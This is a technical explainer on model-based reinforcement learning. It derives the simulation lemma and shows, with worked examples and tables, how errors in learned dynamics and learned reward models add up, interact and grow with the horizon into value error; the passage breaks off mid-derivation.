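# How errors in learned dynamics and learned rewards combine into value error

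## What is being bounded, and which two errors enter?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The trials usually take place in the real environment, where they can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Model-based reinforcement learning moves some or all of them into a learned model of that environment. This model consists of a dynamics model, which predicts what happens next, and a reward model, which predicts how much reward the agent gets. Both are wrong to some degree. A family of theorems, starting with the simulation lemma that Kearns and Singh published in 2002, bounds the gap these errors can create between the agent's predicted and real performance.

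### Decision problems, policies and value

The theorems share one setting, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state after each state and action, a reward function R with values between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a robot carries parcels down a corridor. Its states are positions, and its actions are "step forward" and "wait". A step forward succeeds nine times in ten; otherwise a wheel slips and the robot stays put.

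A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. "Always step forward" is a policy. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

V^π = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the expectation averages over the randomness in the transitions and the policy. In a navigation task with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, a policy that needs d steps has value γ^d, so a detour lowers the value even though the final reward is the same. With γ = 0.9 and d = 5, the value is about 0.59.

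*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the fact that the discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. At γ = 0.99, the process has a 1% chance of ending after each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. This average, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon. Since the reward is at most 1 per step, the effective horizon is also the maximum value of any policy. A value error of 5 is therefore only 0.5% of the maximum when the effective horizon is 1,000, but half of it when the horizon is 10.

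The visit distribution records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later steps counting for less. The weight on a pair (s, a) is (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a). If the robot spends its first step in the corridor and every later step at the delivery desk, then at γ = 0.9 the corridor has weight 0.1 and the desk 0.9. Value is the effective horizon times the average reward under this distribution, so if the reward is 1 per step at the desk and 0 in the corridor, the value is 10 × 0.9 = 9. The visit distribution depends on both the policy and the environment, so changing the transition function can change which states the same policy visits.

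Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If the real robot advances with probability 0.9 and the model predicts 0.8, the distance is 0.1. Many papers instead use the L1 distance, which adds up the differences over all outcomes. In this example it is 0.2 (0.1 for advancing plus 0.1 for staying put), and it is always twice the total variation distance. Constants in two papers can therefore seem to disagree by a factor of two because the papers use different distances.

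Total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a deterministic model places a robot one millimetre from its true position, its total variation distance from the truth is 1, the same as if it had placed the robot in another building. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the dynamics error as the distance between the predicted state and the true one.

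### Training without the real environment

Training in a learned model is a loop, and one pass through it goes like this:

1. The training program takes a real starting state from recorded data.
2. The policy picks an action.
3. The dynamics model produces a next state.
4. The reward model scores the step.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat from the predicted state until the rollout, the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards, reaches its set length.
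6. The training program updates the policy so that actions with high predicted returns become more likely.

The real environment provides data before the updates and is used to evaluate the agent afterwards, but it plays no part in the updates themselves. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train their agent this way with γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. Another network estimates the reward after the end of each rollout.

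Some systems also predict whether the episode has ended. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) describes a model with this output, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses an ensemble to predict rewards and endings. In an MDP, an ending is a move to a state where the reward is zero from then on, so a wrong prediction about it counts as a transition error and needs no separate category.

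Write P̂ and R̂ for the learned transition function and the learned reward, and V̂^π for the value of π in the learned model. The two errors are then

ε_R = max over all (s, a) of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|

ε_P = max over all (s, a) of the total variation distance between P̂(· | s, a) and P(· | s, a).

If the true reward at the desk is 1, the reward model predicts 0.95, and its error is smaller everywhere else, then ε_R is 0.05. If the mistaken 0.8 for a step forward is the dynamics model's worst prediction, then ε_P is 0.1. Both are one-step quantities that describe a single prediction from a given state, but from the second step of a rollout onwards, that state is itself a prediction.

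### Value error and regret

The value error of a policy π is |V̂^π − V^π|, the gap between its value in the learned model and its value in the real environment. Regret is V^π* − V^π̂, the difference in real-environment value between π*, the policy for which that value is highest, and π̂, the policy obtained by training in the model.

A small value error for one policy doesn't guarantee small regret for the policy that training selects. Take an effective horizon of 10 and two policies, A and B. Suppose A is worth 7 both in reality and in the model, while B is worth 2 in reality and 8 in the model. Checking the model on A alone would show a value error of zero. But training in the model picks B, which is worth 5 less than A in reality, so the regret is 5.

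Checking the model's value for the policy that training picked isn't enough to rule out regret either. Suppose instead that A is worth 9 in reality and 5 in the model, while B is worth 6 in both. Training picks B, whose value the model has exactly right, but the regret is still 3 because the model undervalues A.

Large value errors can also be harmless. A reward model that adds 0.1 to every true reward gives every policy a value error of 1 but causes no regret, because the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

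A regret guarantee based on value error has to control that error for every policy that training might choose or reject. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* use the largest value error over all policies, and add a separate term for a training procedure that fails to find the model's best policy. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, adopt the same target for learned simulators. They reject the weaker target of matching only the best achievable value, because two MDPs can have the same best value but no near-optimal policy in common.

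### Worst-case error and average error

Both ε_R and ε_P are maxima over all states and actions, including those that appear in no dataset. In practice, people measure the model's average error on held-out data instead. In *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) list the use of the maximum as a limitation of the simulation lemma, because a small maximum error is hard to achieve and hard to assess in practice. Timor and colleagues also define their errors as maxima, but they substitute mean squared errors on held-out data when they fit their scaling curves.

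A dynamics model's average error can be far smaller than its maximum error, ε_P. Suppose a model is perfect on 999 of 1,000 state-action pairs and completely wrong on the last one, and the held-out data cover all the pairs evenly. The average error is 0.001 and ε_P is 1. A policy that never visits the bad pair is unaffected by it, but one that makes half its visits there faces an average error of 0.5, five hundred times the measured figure. Dann and colleagues raise the same concern about a model with 99% average accuracy that fails on one crucial transition, because a policy can learn to visit that transition repeatedly.

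A bigger test set gives more information only about the distribution that its data came from. If 10,000 randomly drawn held-out transitions contain no failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that failures make up less than about 0.03% of that distribution. Training can take the policy to states outside it, and the test tells us nothing about failures there.

There is some direct evidence that the choice of measure matters. Dann and colleagues trained simulators for five control tasks on data that under-represented the regions where the dynamics change sharply, such as joint limits and ground contact. On the pendulum task, a simulator fitted in the standard way had a root-mean-square error of 0.055 over the whole space and 0.178 in the sensitive regions. Their own method *raised* the overall error to 0.076 and cut the error in the sensitive regions to 0.081. Someone choosing between the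 two simulators by average error would have taken the first one. (In the other four tasks both errors fell, so the conflict isn't universal. And an error averaged over a region is still not a maximum.)

As a compromise, *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that averages the total variation error over the policy's visit distribution in the learned model, taking the reward as known. This average is more relevant, but the distribution shifts with every policy update, and measuring the error in new places requires new real data. Luo and colleagues give another version that uses the average error over the recorded data. It adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data, and training is meant to change the policy in this way.

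### Where the reward comes from

The original simulation lemma has a term for reward error, but much of the later theory leaves it out. Dann and colleagues take the reward as known "for ease of presentation" in their main analysis and treat joint learning of rewards and transitions separately. In lectures on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, Jamieson builds the learned MDP from estimated transitions and the true reward. Luo and colleagues note that many tasks have an explicitly defined reward, and they drop the reward error from their refined lemma as "not essential".

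Treating the reward function as known is sensible for games and simulated robots. A game has a score counter, and an engineer who wants a robot arm to reach a target can write down the distance to it. The same formula applies to real and predicted states, so ε_R is zero by construction. The reward computed during a rollout may still be wrong, but only because the dynamics model predicted the wrong state, and ε_P already includes that error.

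The assumption fails when nobody can write a formula for the reward, such as when it depends on whether a customer would be happy with the flight an agent booked, or whether a summary is faithful. The reward then comes from a learned judge, perhaps a network fitted to human ratings or a language model instructed to grade the result. Dann and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback has no true reward function, only a learned proxy. Since ε_R is a distance from R̂ to R, someone has to define R, for example as what a careful human would decide, before ε_R means much.

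Judges can be inaccurate. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose language models predicted which of two machine-learning programs would score higher if executed. They were right on 53–62% of held-out pairs, where chance is 50%. Predicting the result of a run is probably harder than grading a finished one, so these figures may not hold for judges in general.

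Pairwise accuracy does not measure ε_R. Lee and colleagues give an example in which one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. A judge that always picks the more likely winner would choose the second program, even though its expected score is only about 0.31.

The effect of a judge's errors also depends on whether they average out. Timor and colleagues prove that, for REINFORCE, a classical policy optimisation method, independent zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves the expected update unchanged, and that averaging over more rollouts reduces the extra variance. More rollouts or repeat gradings do not remove a systematic bias that favours some policies over others, such as a tendency to overrate long answers. ε_R measures bias, meaning the gap between the judge's expected score and the true reward.

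### What the bounds have to answer

Suppose γ = 0.99 and values run from 0 to 100. The reward model is off by at most 0.02 at any step, and the dynamics model misplaces at most 1% of the probability. Both would be good by most standards. Is the model's value for a given policy then off by 2, by 20, or by nearly the whole range?

Two further questions are how much of that gap each model causes, and whether the two errors simply add or an error in one model amplifies the effect of an error in the other. The answers affect how to divide a fixed budget between transitions and reward labels, which have different prices. The maximum over "all states" in the definition of ε_R is also a problem, because the dynamics model can generate states that the real environment would never produce, and the reward model has to score those as well. All of this concerns a policy fixed in advance. It leaves open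 whether a training procedure that searches through millions of policies for the highest predicted value ends up at the ones where both errors push the prediction in the same direction.

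## How does a one-step error grow into a value error?

For a fixed policy, the simulation lemma expresses the value error as a sum of the one-step errors over the states the policy visits. Each transition error is weighted by the future reward it can affect.

### A lemma about exploration

The lemma began as one step in a proof about exploration. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, wanted an algorithm that learns to act almost optimally in an unknown MDP, within a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and the horizon. Earlier guarantees for general MDPs held only in the limit of endless experience. (The timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* lists a first version of the paper at a 1998 conference.)

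Their algorithm, E³ (for "Explicit Explore or Exploit"), models only part of the environment. A state counts as known once the agent has visited it often enough for its estimates there to be reliable. Until then, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often in that state. The partial model keeps the known states and replaces all the others with a single dead end that gives no reward. The agent makes two plans in this model, one to collect as much reward as possible and one to reach the dead end, which in the real environment means reaching an unknown state. Kearns and Singh prove that either the first plan is close to optimal or the second has a good chance of reaching an unknown state.

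The agent chooses between the plans by the results the model predicts, so the proof works only if those predictions are close to the real results. The simulation lemma guarantees that they are, and it also determines how many times the agent must visit a state before the state counts as known.

The 2002 version is far more demanding than the one used today. It requires every transition probability and every reward to be accurate to within about (ε/(N·T·G))², where ε is the acceptable value error, N is the number of states, T is the horizon and G is the largest possible return over T steps. The square arises because the proof compares the two environments path by path. The probability of a path is a product of T transition probabilities, so small relative errors in the factors give a small relative error in the product. But an absolute error that is negligible for a probability of 0.5 can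 be enormous relative to a probability of 0.000001. Kearns and Singh therefore bound the contribution of paths that contain very rare transitions separately.

For a problem with 10 states, γ = 0.99 and an acceptable value error of 10 out of 100, T is about 230 and the required accuracy is roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constant factors. Kearns and Singh only needed the requirement to be polynomial, and they note that they did not seriously try to minimise their bounds.

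The linear bound now called the "simulation lemma" came later. According to Lobel and Parr, a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced the condition on single probabilities with a condition on whole next-state distributions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the lemma as a key tool for comparing one policy's value in two MDPs, such as the real environment and an estimate of it.

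### Subtracting two Bellman equations

The modern proof starts from the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. Fix a policy and average over its actions. P then becomes a table with one row per state, which lists the probability of each next state, and R becomes a list with one reward per state. Write V and V̂ for the policy's values in the real environment and in the model. The two Bellman equations are

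V = R + γPV

V̂ = R̂ + γP̂V̂

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the awkward difference γPV − γP̂V̂, in which both the tables and the values differ. Adding and subtracting γPV̂ separates the two:

V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂ + γP(V − V̂)

The value error now appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left and solving gives

V − V̂ = (I − γP)⁻¹ [(R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂]

where I is the identity matrix. This is an exact equation, with no approximation or worst case in it yet.

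R − R̂ is the reward model's error in each state. The term γ(P − P̂)V̂ is the dynamics model's error in units of value. It is the discounted change in the average estimated value of the next state when the real next-state distribution replaces the predicted one. If the dynamics model confuses two states with the same estimated value, this term is zero, however wrong the prediction is.

The factor in front, (I − γP)⁻¹, equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, where P^t gives the probability of being in each state after t steps. Its row for a starting state therefore lists the expected discounted number of visits to every state. Each row sums to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, so it is the discounted visit distribution multiplied by the effective horizon.

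Suppose the parcel robot is in the corridor, one step from the delivery desk, where it stays once it arrives, and γ = 0.9. The errors are the same as before: in the model, a step forward succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, and each step at the desk earns a reward of 0.95 instead of 1. Solving the two Bellman equations shows that the robot's position is really worth 8.90 but is worth 8.34 in the model, a value error of 0.56.

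The identity splits this error into a reward part and a dynamics part. Starting in the corridor, the robot makes 1.10 discounted visits to the corridor and 8.90 to the desk. Each visit to the desk adds a reward error of 0.05, or 0.445 in total. In the corridor, the dynamics model moves 0.1 of the probability from the desk, which is worth 9.5 in the model, to the corridor, which is worth 8.34. This adds 0.9 × 0.1 × (9.5 − 8.34) = 0.104 per visit, or 0.115 in total. The two parts sum to 0.56.

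The parts can also cancel, because each can be positive or negative. If the dynamics model had erred the other way and predicted that a step forward always succeeds, its part would be −0.094, and the value error would fall to 0.35.

The matrix notation assumes that the policy looks only at the current state, but many agents also remember earlier steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves a version of the result for such policies, with both reward and transition errors, by applying the same argument to whole histories instead of single states.

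### Real visits or model visits

Adding and subtracting γP̂V instead of γPV̂ gives a mirror image of the identity:

V − V̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ [(R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V]

This model-visit form counts how often the policy visits each state in the model and measures transition errors with the true value, while the real-visit form above counts visits in the real environment and uses the model's value. The lecture notes *Model-based RL under the Generative Model Setting* use the real-visit form, and Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* uses the model-visit form. Both assume the reward is known. The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* prove the model-visit form with both reward and transition errors included.

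For the robot, the model-visit form gives 1.22 visits to the corridor and 8.78 to the desk. The dynamics model contributes 0.121 to the value error and the reward model contributes 0.439, compared with 0.115 and 0.445 before. The total is 0.56 either way. So when both models are wrong, there is no unique way to divide the value error between them, although the two divisions are close here.

The forms differ more in the data they need. The real-visit form suits an agent that can run its policy in the real environment. For every real step from s to s′ with reward r, compute

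r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

On average, this equals the bracket in the identity at state s. V̂ comes from the model, so no other real data are needed. The discounted sum of these quantities over a whole rollout is the observed return minus the predicted value of the starting state, which can be computed without the identity. The individual terms are useful because they show where the prediction went wrong.

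Rollouts for the model-visit form require only computation. But the bracket contains the real reward and the real next-state distribution at every state the model generates, along with the true value of the states that follow. Measuring these requires starting the real environment in any chosen state. The lecture notes assume this kind of access, which they compare to having a simulator or a board game that can be set up in any position. A real warehouse or customer can't be set up this way, and some generated states may have no real counterpart. The model-visit form is still useful in proofs, because V may have a known upper limit even when nobody can measure it.

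Records collected by a different policy do not fit either form directly, since they follow neither visit distribution.

### From the identity to the linear bound

To get a bound, replace each factor in the identity with its worst case. The reward error in any state is at most ε_R.

For the transition error, think of the dynamics model as taking a share of the probability, at most ε_P, away from some next states and giving it to others. Moving a unit of probability changes the average by at most the difference between the best and the worst next state. With rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so this difference is at most 1/(1−γ). The transition error therefore costs at most γε_P/(1−γ) per visit. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives

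|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_P/(1−γ)²

Value error scales with the effective horizon for reward errors and with its square for transition errors. If the reward model is off by 0.05 at one step, the predicted return is off by 0.05, and the next step starts from the right state. A wrong transition puts the agent in the wrong state, which also affects the rewards predicted for later steps. At γ = 0.99, a 1% chance at a single step of landing in a state worth 0 instead of one worth 100 lowers the predicted return by about 1. Repeating either error over an effective horizon of 100 steps multiplies its effect by 100.

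Luo and colleagues conclude from the same bound that the reward error "is not severe compared to the model error". This conclusion is based on the coefficients of the two errors. Whether the conclusion holds for a particular pair of models also depends on the sizes of ε_R and ε_P, and a learned judge can easily have a much larger one-step error than a good dynamics model.

With γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0.05 and ε_P = 0.01, the reward term is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the transition term is 0.99 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 99, so the bound is 104. Every policy's value lies between 0 and 100, so two values can never differ by more than 100, and the bound gives no information. Improving the reward model to ε_R = 0.02 lowers the bound only to 101, which is still too large to be informative.

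The same one-step errors give a useful bound when the horizon is short:

| γ | Effective horizon (largest value) | Reward term | Transition term | Sum as a share of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 3.8 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 99 | 104% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 17 | 1,108 | 337% |

The reward term is 5% of the largest value in every row, so all of the deterioration comes from the transition term. That term reaches the largest value on its own when ε_P = (1−γ)/γ, which is approximately 1−γ, the probability that the process ends after a given step. As a rule of thumb, the linear bound is informative only if the probability that the dynamics model misplaces per step is smaller than the probability that the process ends there. At γ = 0.997, the discount factor that Hafner and colleagues use, ε_P must therefore be below about 0.3%. To guarantee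 a value error of at most 10 at γ = 0.99, with ε_R still at 0.05, ε_P would have to be no more than about 0.0005.

A worst case from Lobel and Parr shows that the second horizon factor is real when errors are small, and not a by-product of a crude proof. In the true environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a small chance at every step of dropping into a state that gives 0 forever. If that chance is 0.0001, the model's value is 99.02 instead of 100. The value error is therefore 0.98, close to the linear bound of 0.99.

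At ε_P = 0.01 the bound is too large because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. It assumes that the agent has a 1% chance of dropping out at every step in the model, and that the good state keeps its full value of 100 there. The constant risk would lower that value, and Lobel and Parr's tight version of the lemma accounts for this. Dann and colleagues cite their work for the claim that the horizon dependence is "structurally tight", so that improvements must come from how one trains the model. This is right for small errors, but for errors around 1−γ and above, much of the linear bound's size comes from looseness in the analysis.

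### Episodes with a fixed length

The same proof works for the many tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, H, and have no discounting. Subtracting the Bellman equations at the first step leaves that step's error plus the value difference at the second step. Repeating the subtraction at each later step adds that step's error, until the episode ends and both values are zero. Zhang (2025), in *Generative Models*, derives both the real-visit and model-visit forms this way for transition errors.

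The bound, which Lobel and Parr also prove, is

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R·H + ε_P·H(H−1)/2

The transition term is again quadratic in H, but with a factor of one half. An error at the first step can affect the reward from the H−1 steps that follow, an error at the second step can affect the reward from H−2 steps, and an error at the last step affects no later reward. These counts add up to H(H−1)/2. With discounting, the number of later steps that count does not decline in this way, because the effective horizon ahead is the same at every step.

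For H = 100 and the same one-step errors, the reward term is 5 and the transition term is 49.5, so the bound is 54.5 out of 100, which is weak but still rules out some values. At H = 200 the terms are 10 and 199, and the bound exceeds the largest possible value of 200. At H = 10 the terms are nearly equal, at 0.5 and 0.45. They are equal at 11 steps, and beyond that the transition term is larger. Luo and colleagues say the quadratic growth is why some systems keep their rollouts in the model to fewer than 10 steps.

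### When the second horizon factor disappears

The second factor of 1/(1−γ) in the proof is the largest possible difference in value between two next states. If a task limits that difference to a smaller number, that number replaces the factor.

One way to limit it is to cap the total reward of an episode at 1, as when an agent earns 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. The true value of every state is then at most 1. By the model-visit form, the transition term is at most γε_P/(1−γ), with only one factor of the horizon. (The real-visit form is less convenient here, because errors in the learned reward can push V̂ above 1.)

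Lee and colleagues bound the value error for a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the final state. The error is at most ε_eval + min{1, H·ε_sim}, where ε_eval is the judge's error on the final state and ε_sim is the one-step transition error. The judge scores each rollout only once, so its error is not multiplied by the horizon H.

However, capping the total reward at 1 does not make long tasks any easier. With H = 100 and ε_sim = 0.01, the transition term is already 1, the whole range of possible values. In the discounted example, the cap changes the transition term from 99 out of 100 to 0.99 out of 1, because dividing all the rewards by 100 divides both the term and the largest possible value by 100. The error should be compared with the largest possible value, and relative to that value, the transition term is proportional to the horizon in both cases.

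Suppose a task's total reward is capped at 1, but the reward model scores every step and may be off by 0.05 each time. Over 100 effective steps, these errors can add up to 5, five times the maximum total reward. A reward model with the same error that scores only the outcome adds at most 0.05. In sparse-reward tasks, small reward errors at every step can therefore contribute more to the value error than the dynamics model does.

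*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a variant of the lemma in which transition and reward errors have equal weight, summed over the states that the policy reaches in the real environment. The identity gives equal weights when no remaining value exceeds 1. Each error's contribution to the value error then grows linearly with the horizon, because both errors can occur at every step.

Wang, Du and colleagues, in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?*, argue for the cap because it allows a fair comparison between tasks of different lengths. They show that if all the transition probabilities and rewards of such a task are rounded to a grid, the loss from planning with the rounded version grows only linearly with H. Their main result is that an agent can find a near-optimal policy with a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically with H. They prove this without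 estimating a model and bounding its errors step by step. The horizon factors in the simulation lemma therefore describe what happens when an agent relies on one-step predictions, and don't prove that long tasks are inherently hard to learn.

The difference in value is also small when mistakes are easy to undo. The transition term is at most γε_P·span(V̂)/(1−γ), where span(V̂) is the gap between the highest and lowest values in the model. This span can be computed from the model alone, and the true span can replace it if known.

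Suppose that under the policy, the agent can get from any state to any other in 5 steps on average. With rewards of at most 1 per step, it loses at most 5 steps of reward by being in the wrong state, so the span is at most 5. At γ = 0.99 and ε_P = 0.01, the transition term drops from 99 to 4.95. Adding the reward term of 5 gives a bound of about 10 instead of 104 for the same model errors.

The parcel robot is another such case. With γ = 0.9, ε_R = 0.05 and ε_P = 0.1, the general formula gives 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, but the actual value error is 0.56. A slipping wheel only delays the robot, and the model's values for the corridor and the desk differ by 1.16. Using this span in place of 10 reduces the bound to 1.54. If the robot could instead fall down a staircase and never deliver another parcel, the span would be close to the full effective horizon, and the bound would again include a second factor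 of that horizon.

When the model's errors come only from having too few samples, a bound that is quadratic in the effective horizon becomes a data requirement that grows with the horizon's fourth power, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. *Model-based RL under the Generative Model Setting* gives a formula that, for 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.99, requires about 270 million samples of each state-action pair to find a policy whose value is within 10 of the best policy's with 95% confidence. Jamieson presents a sharper analysis that uses the variance of the optimal value across next states instead of its full range. This reduces the exponent from four to three, which no algorithm can improve on except for logarithmic factors. The reduction relies on the errors being random sampling errors, so it does not apply to a neural network that is wrong in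 the same direction however much data it is trained on.

### Why papers give different constants

Published versions of the linear bound often differ by a factor of two. One reason is that some use L1 distance, which makes the running example's ε_P 0.02 instead of 0.01. The other is that their proofs measure the size of the value function differently.

Many proofs multiply the L1 distance by the largest value. With values between 0 and 100, this bounds the error per visit at 0.02 × 100 = 2 before discounting. But P and P̂ both sum to 1, so subtracting the same number from every value doesn't change (P − P̂)V̂. Lobel and Parr, following a proof by Jiang, subtract the midpoint. The values then run from −50 to 50, and the bound falls to 0.02 × 50 = 1. Multiplying the total variation distance by the span gives the same bound directly, 0.01 × 100 = 1.

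With ε₁ for the L1 error, so that ε₁ = 2ε_P, the versions compare as follows at γ = 0.99 and ε_P = 0.01:

| What the proof multiplies | Transition term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance × span | γε_P/(1−γ)² | 99 |
| L1 distance × half the span | γε₁/(2(1−γ)²) | 99 |
| L1 distance × largest value | γε₁/(1−γ)² | 198 |
| L1 distance × largest value, with γ rounded up to 1 | ε₁/(1−γ)² | 200 |

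Luo et al. and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) use the version with half the span. Jamieson multiplies by the largest value instead, which gives 198, and *Model-based RL under the Generative Model Setting* also drops γ, which gives 200. All of these bounds are valid, but the last two are looser.

*Certainty Equivalence* simplifies further by defining a single model error D, the larger of the reward error and the L1 transition error, and bounding the value error by D/(1−γ)². In the running example, D is the reward error, 0.05, so the bound is 500. The formula multiplies the reward error by the horizon twice, although once is enough. This is harmless in a proof about polynomial growth, but it hides the fact that the two errors scale differently with the horizon.

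Mixing conventions is worse than using a loose constant. Someone who measures a total variation error of 0.01 and puts it into the formula that uses half the span gets 49.5 instead of 99, and 49.5 isn't a valid bound on the transition term.

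## Do the two errors add or multiply when the policy is fixed?

The linear bound, which adds a reward term to a transition term, is a valid upper limit, but it doesn't show that the errors themselves add. They add only if a reward error changes the value estimate by the same amount whether or not the dynamics model is also wrong. In general the two amounts differ, and the difference depends on the product of the two errors.

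### Replacing one component at a time

One way to separate the errors is to compute the policy's value in two hybrid environments as well. One hybrid combines the real dynamics with the learned reward, and the other combines the learned dynamics with the true reward. For the parcel robot, with γ = 0.9 and the same errors as before, the four values are:

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
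| Real dynamics | 8.901 | 8.456 |
| Learned dynamics | 8.780 | 8.341 |

Going from the real environment (top left) to the full model (bottom right) lowers the value by 0.560. Replacing the reward first attributes 0.445 of this drop to the reward model and 0.115 to the dynamics model, as in the real-visit form. Replacing the dynamics first attributes 0.439 to the reward model and 0.121 to the dynamics model, as in the model-visit form.

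The two reward parts differ by 0.006. This difference is the interaction term:

[(I − γP)⁻¹ − (I − γP̂)⁻¹](R − R̂)

The square bracket counts how many more discounted visits each state receives in the real environment than in the model. The robot makes 0.12 more visits to the desk in reality, and the reward model is off by 0.05 on each of them, which gives 0.006. The full account of the value error is then

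V − V̂ = (effect of the reward error alone) + (effect of the dynamics error alone) − (interaction)

or 0.445 + 0.121 − 0.006 for the robot. The interaction is zero if both environments produce the same visits. It is also zero if the reward model is off by the same amount in every state, because the total number of discounted visits is the effective horizon in both environments.

To see how large the interaction can get, rewrite the square bracket as γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P − P̂)(I − γP̂)⁻¹ and work from right to left. Adding up the reward errors over the model's visits gives each state a number between −ε_R/(1−γ) and ε_R/(1−γ). Moving a share ε_P of the probability between states changes the average of these numbers by at most ε_P times their span, which is 2ε_R/(1−γ). Repeating this over all the discounted visits multiplies it by 1/(1−γ). The interaction is therefore at most

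2γε_Pε_R/(1−γ)²

With the running numbers (γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0.05, ε_P = 0.01), this limit on the interaction is 9.9, while the reward term of the linear bound is only 5. Their ratio is 2γε_P/(1−γ), or roughly twice ε_P times the effective horizon, so treating the errors as additive is reasonable only when ε_P times the effective horizon is small. At ε_P = 0.0005 the interaction is at most about a tenth of the reward term, but at ε_P = 0.01 the effect of a reward error can depend heavily on the dynamics model.

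The two errors together can change the value by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a policy stays in a state with reward 0, and the dynamics model wrongly adds a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0.9. The reward model predicts 0.95 for the second state and is correct for the first. The reward error alone has no effect on the value because the policy never reaches the second state. The dynamics error alone inflates the value by 44.8. Both errors together inflate it by 47.3, which is more than the sum of their separate effects.

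Several recent papers nevertheless write their bounds as sums. Timor and colleagues describe the dynamics and reward terms in their bound as having "independently controllable coefficients", and use this separation to divide a data budget. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) splits the error of a predicted reward into the reward model's own one-step error and the error from scoring the wrong state. The second part depends on how sharply the *learned* reward changes between states, so the dynamics term also depends on the reward model. This split corresponds to replacing the true reward with the learned one first, and then replacing the dynamics. Such sums are valid upper bounds, but their terms can be read as the separate contributions of the two models only if the interaction between the errors is small.

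### The probability that both environments share

Lobel and Parr found the exact worst-case value error for given ε_R and ε_P. Their proof tracks how much the state distributions of the real environment and the model still overlap after t steps.

Suppose the same policy runs in both environments from the same starting state. After t steps, each environment has a probability distribution over states. The overlap between the two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance between them, and it is 1 at the start.

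From any given state, the two environments' next-state distributions differ by at most ε_P, so at each step at least a fraction 1 − ε_P of the shared probability stays shared. The rest may end up in the same state by coincidence, which can only raise the overlap. After t steps, the overlap is therefore at least (1 − ε_P)^t.

The usual recursive proof bounds the distance between the distributions by adding ε_P at every step. With ε_P = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 200, although total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The overlap argument shows that the distributions still share at least 36.6% of their probability after 100 steps and 13.4% after 200, because each step can separate at most 1% of the probability they still share.

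The rest of the proof turns overlap into value. On the shared part, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the part that has separated, the worst possibility is that the real environment pays 1 and the model pays 0. If m is the overlap at some step, the reward error at that step is at most mε_R + (1 − m). Substituting (1 − ε_P)^t for m, discounting and summing over all steps gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P))

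Lobel and Parr write this with the L1 distance, so their transition error appears divided by two.

No better bound is possible from ε_R and ε_P alone, because a version of Lobel and Parr's worst case reaches this one exactly. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the model, it has probability ε_P per step of moving to a state with reward 0, where it stays forever, and the reward in the first state is only 1 − ε_R. The first state's real value is 1/(1−γ), and its value in the model is (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P)).

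Lobel and Parr point out that the transition error acts here like a change in the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and ε_P = 0.01, reward in the model stops if the process ends or the agent drops out, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% per step instead of 1%. The model's effective horizon is therefore about 50 steps instead of 100, and the reward per step is 0.95 instead of 1.

### What multiplies in the worst case

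The role of each error is easier to see when the bound is a share of the largest possible value. Multiplying the theorem by 1−γ gives

1 − (1−ε_R) · (1−γ)/(1−γ(1−ε_P))

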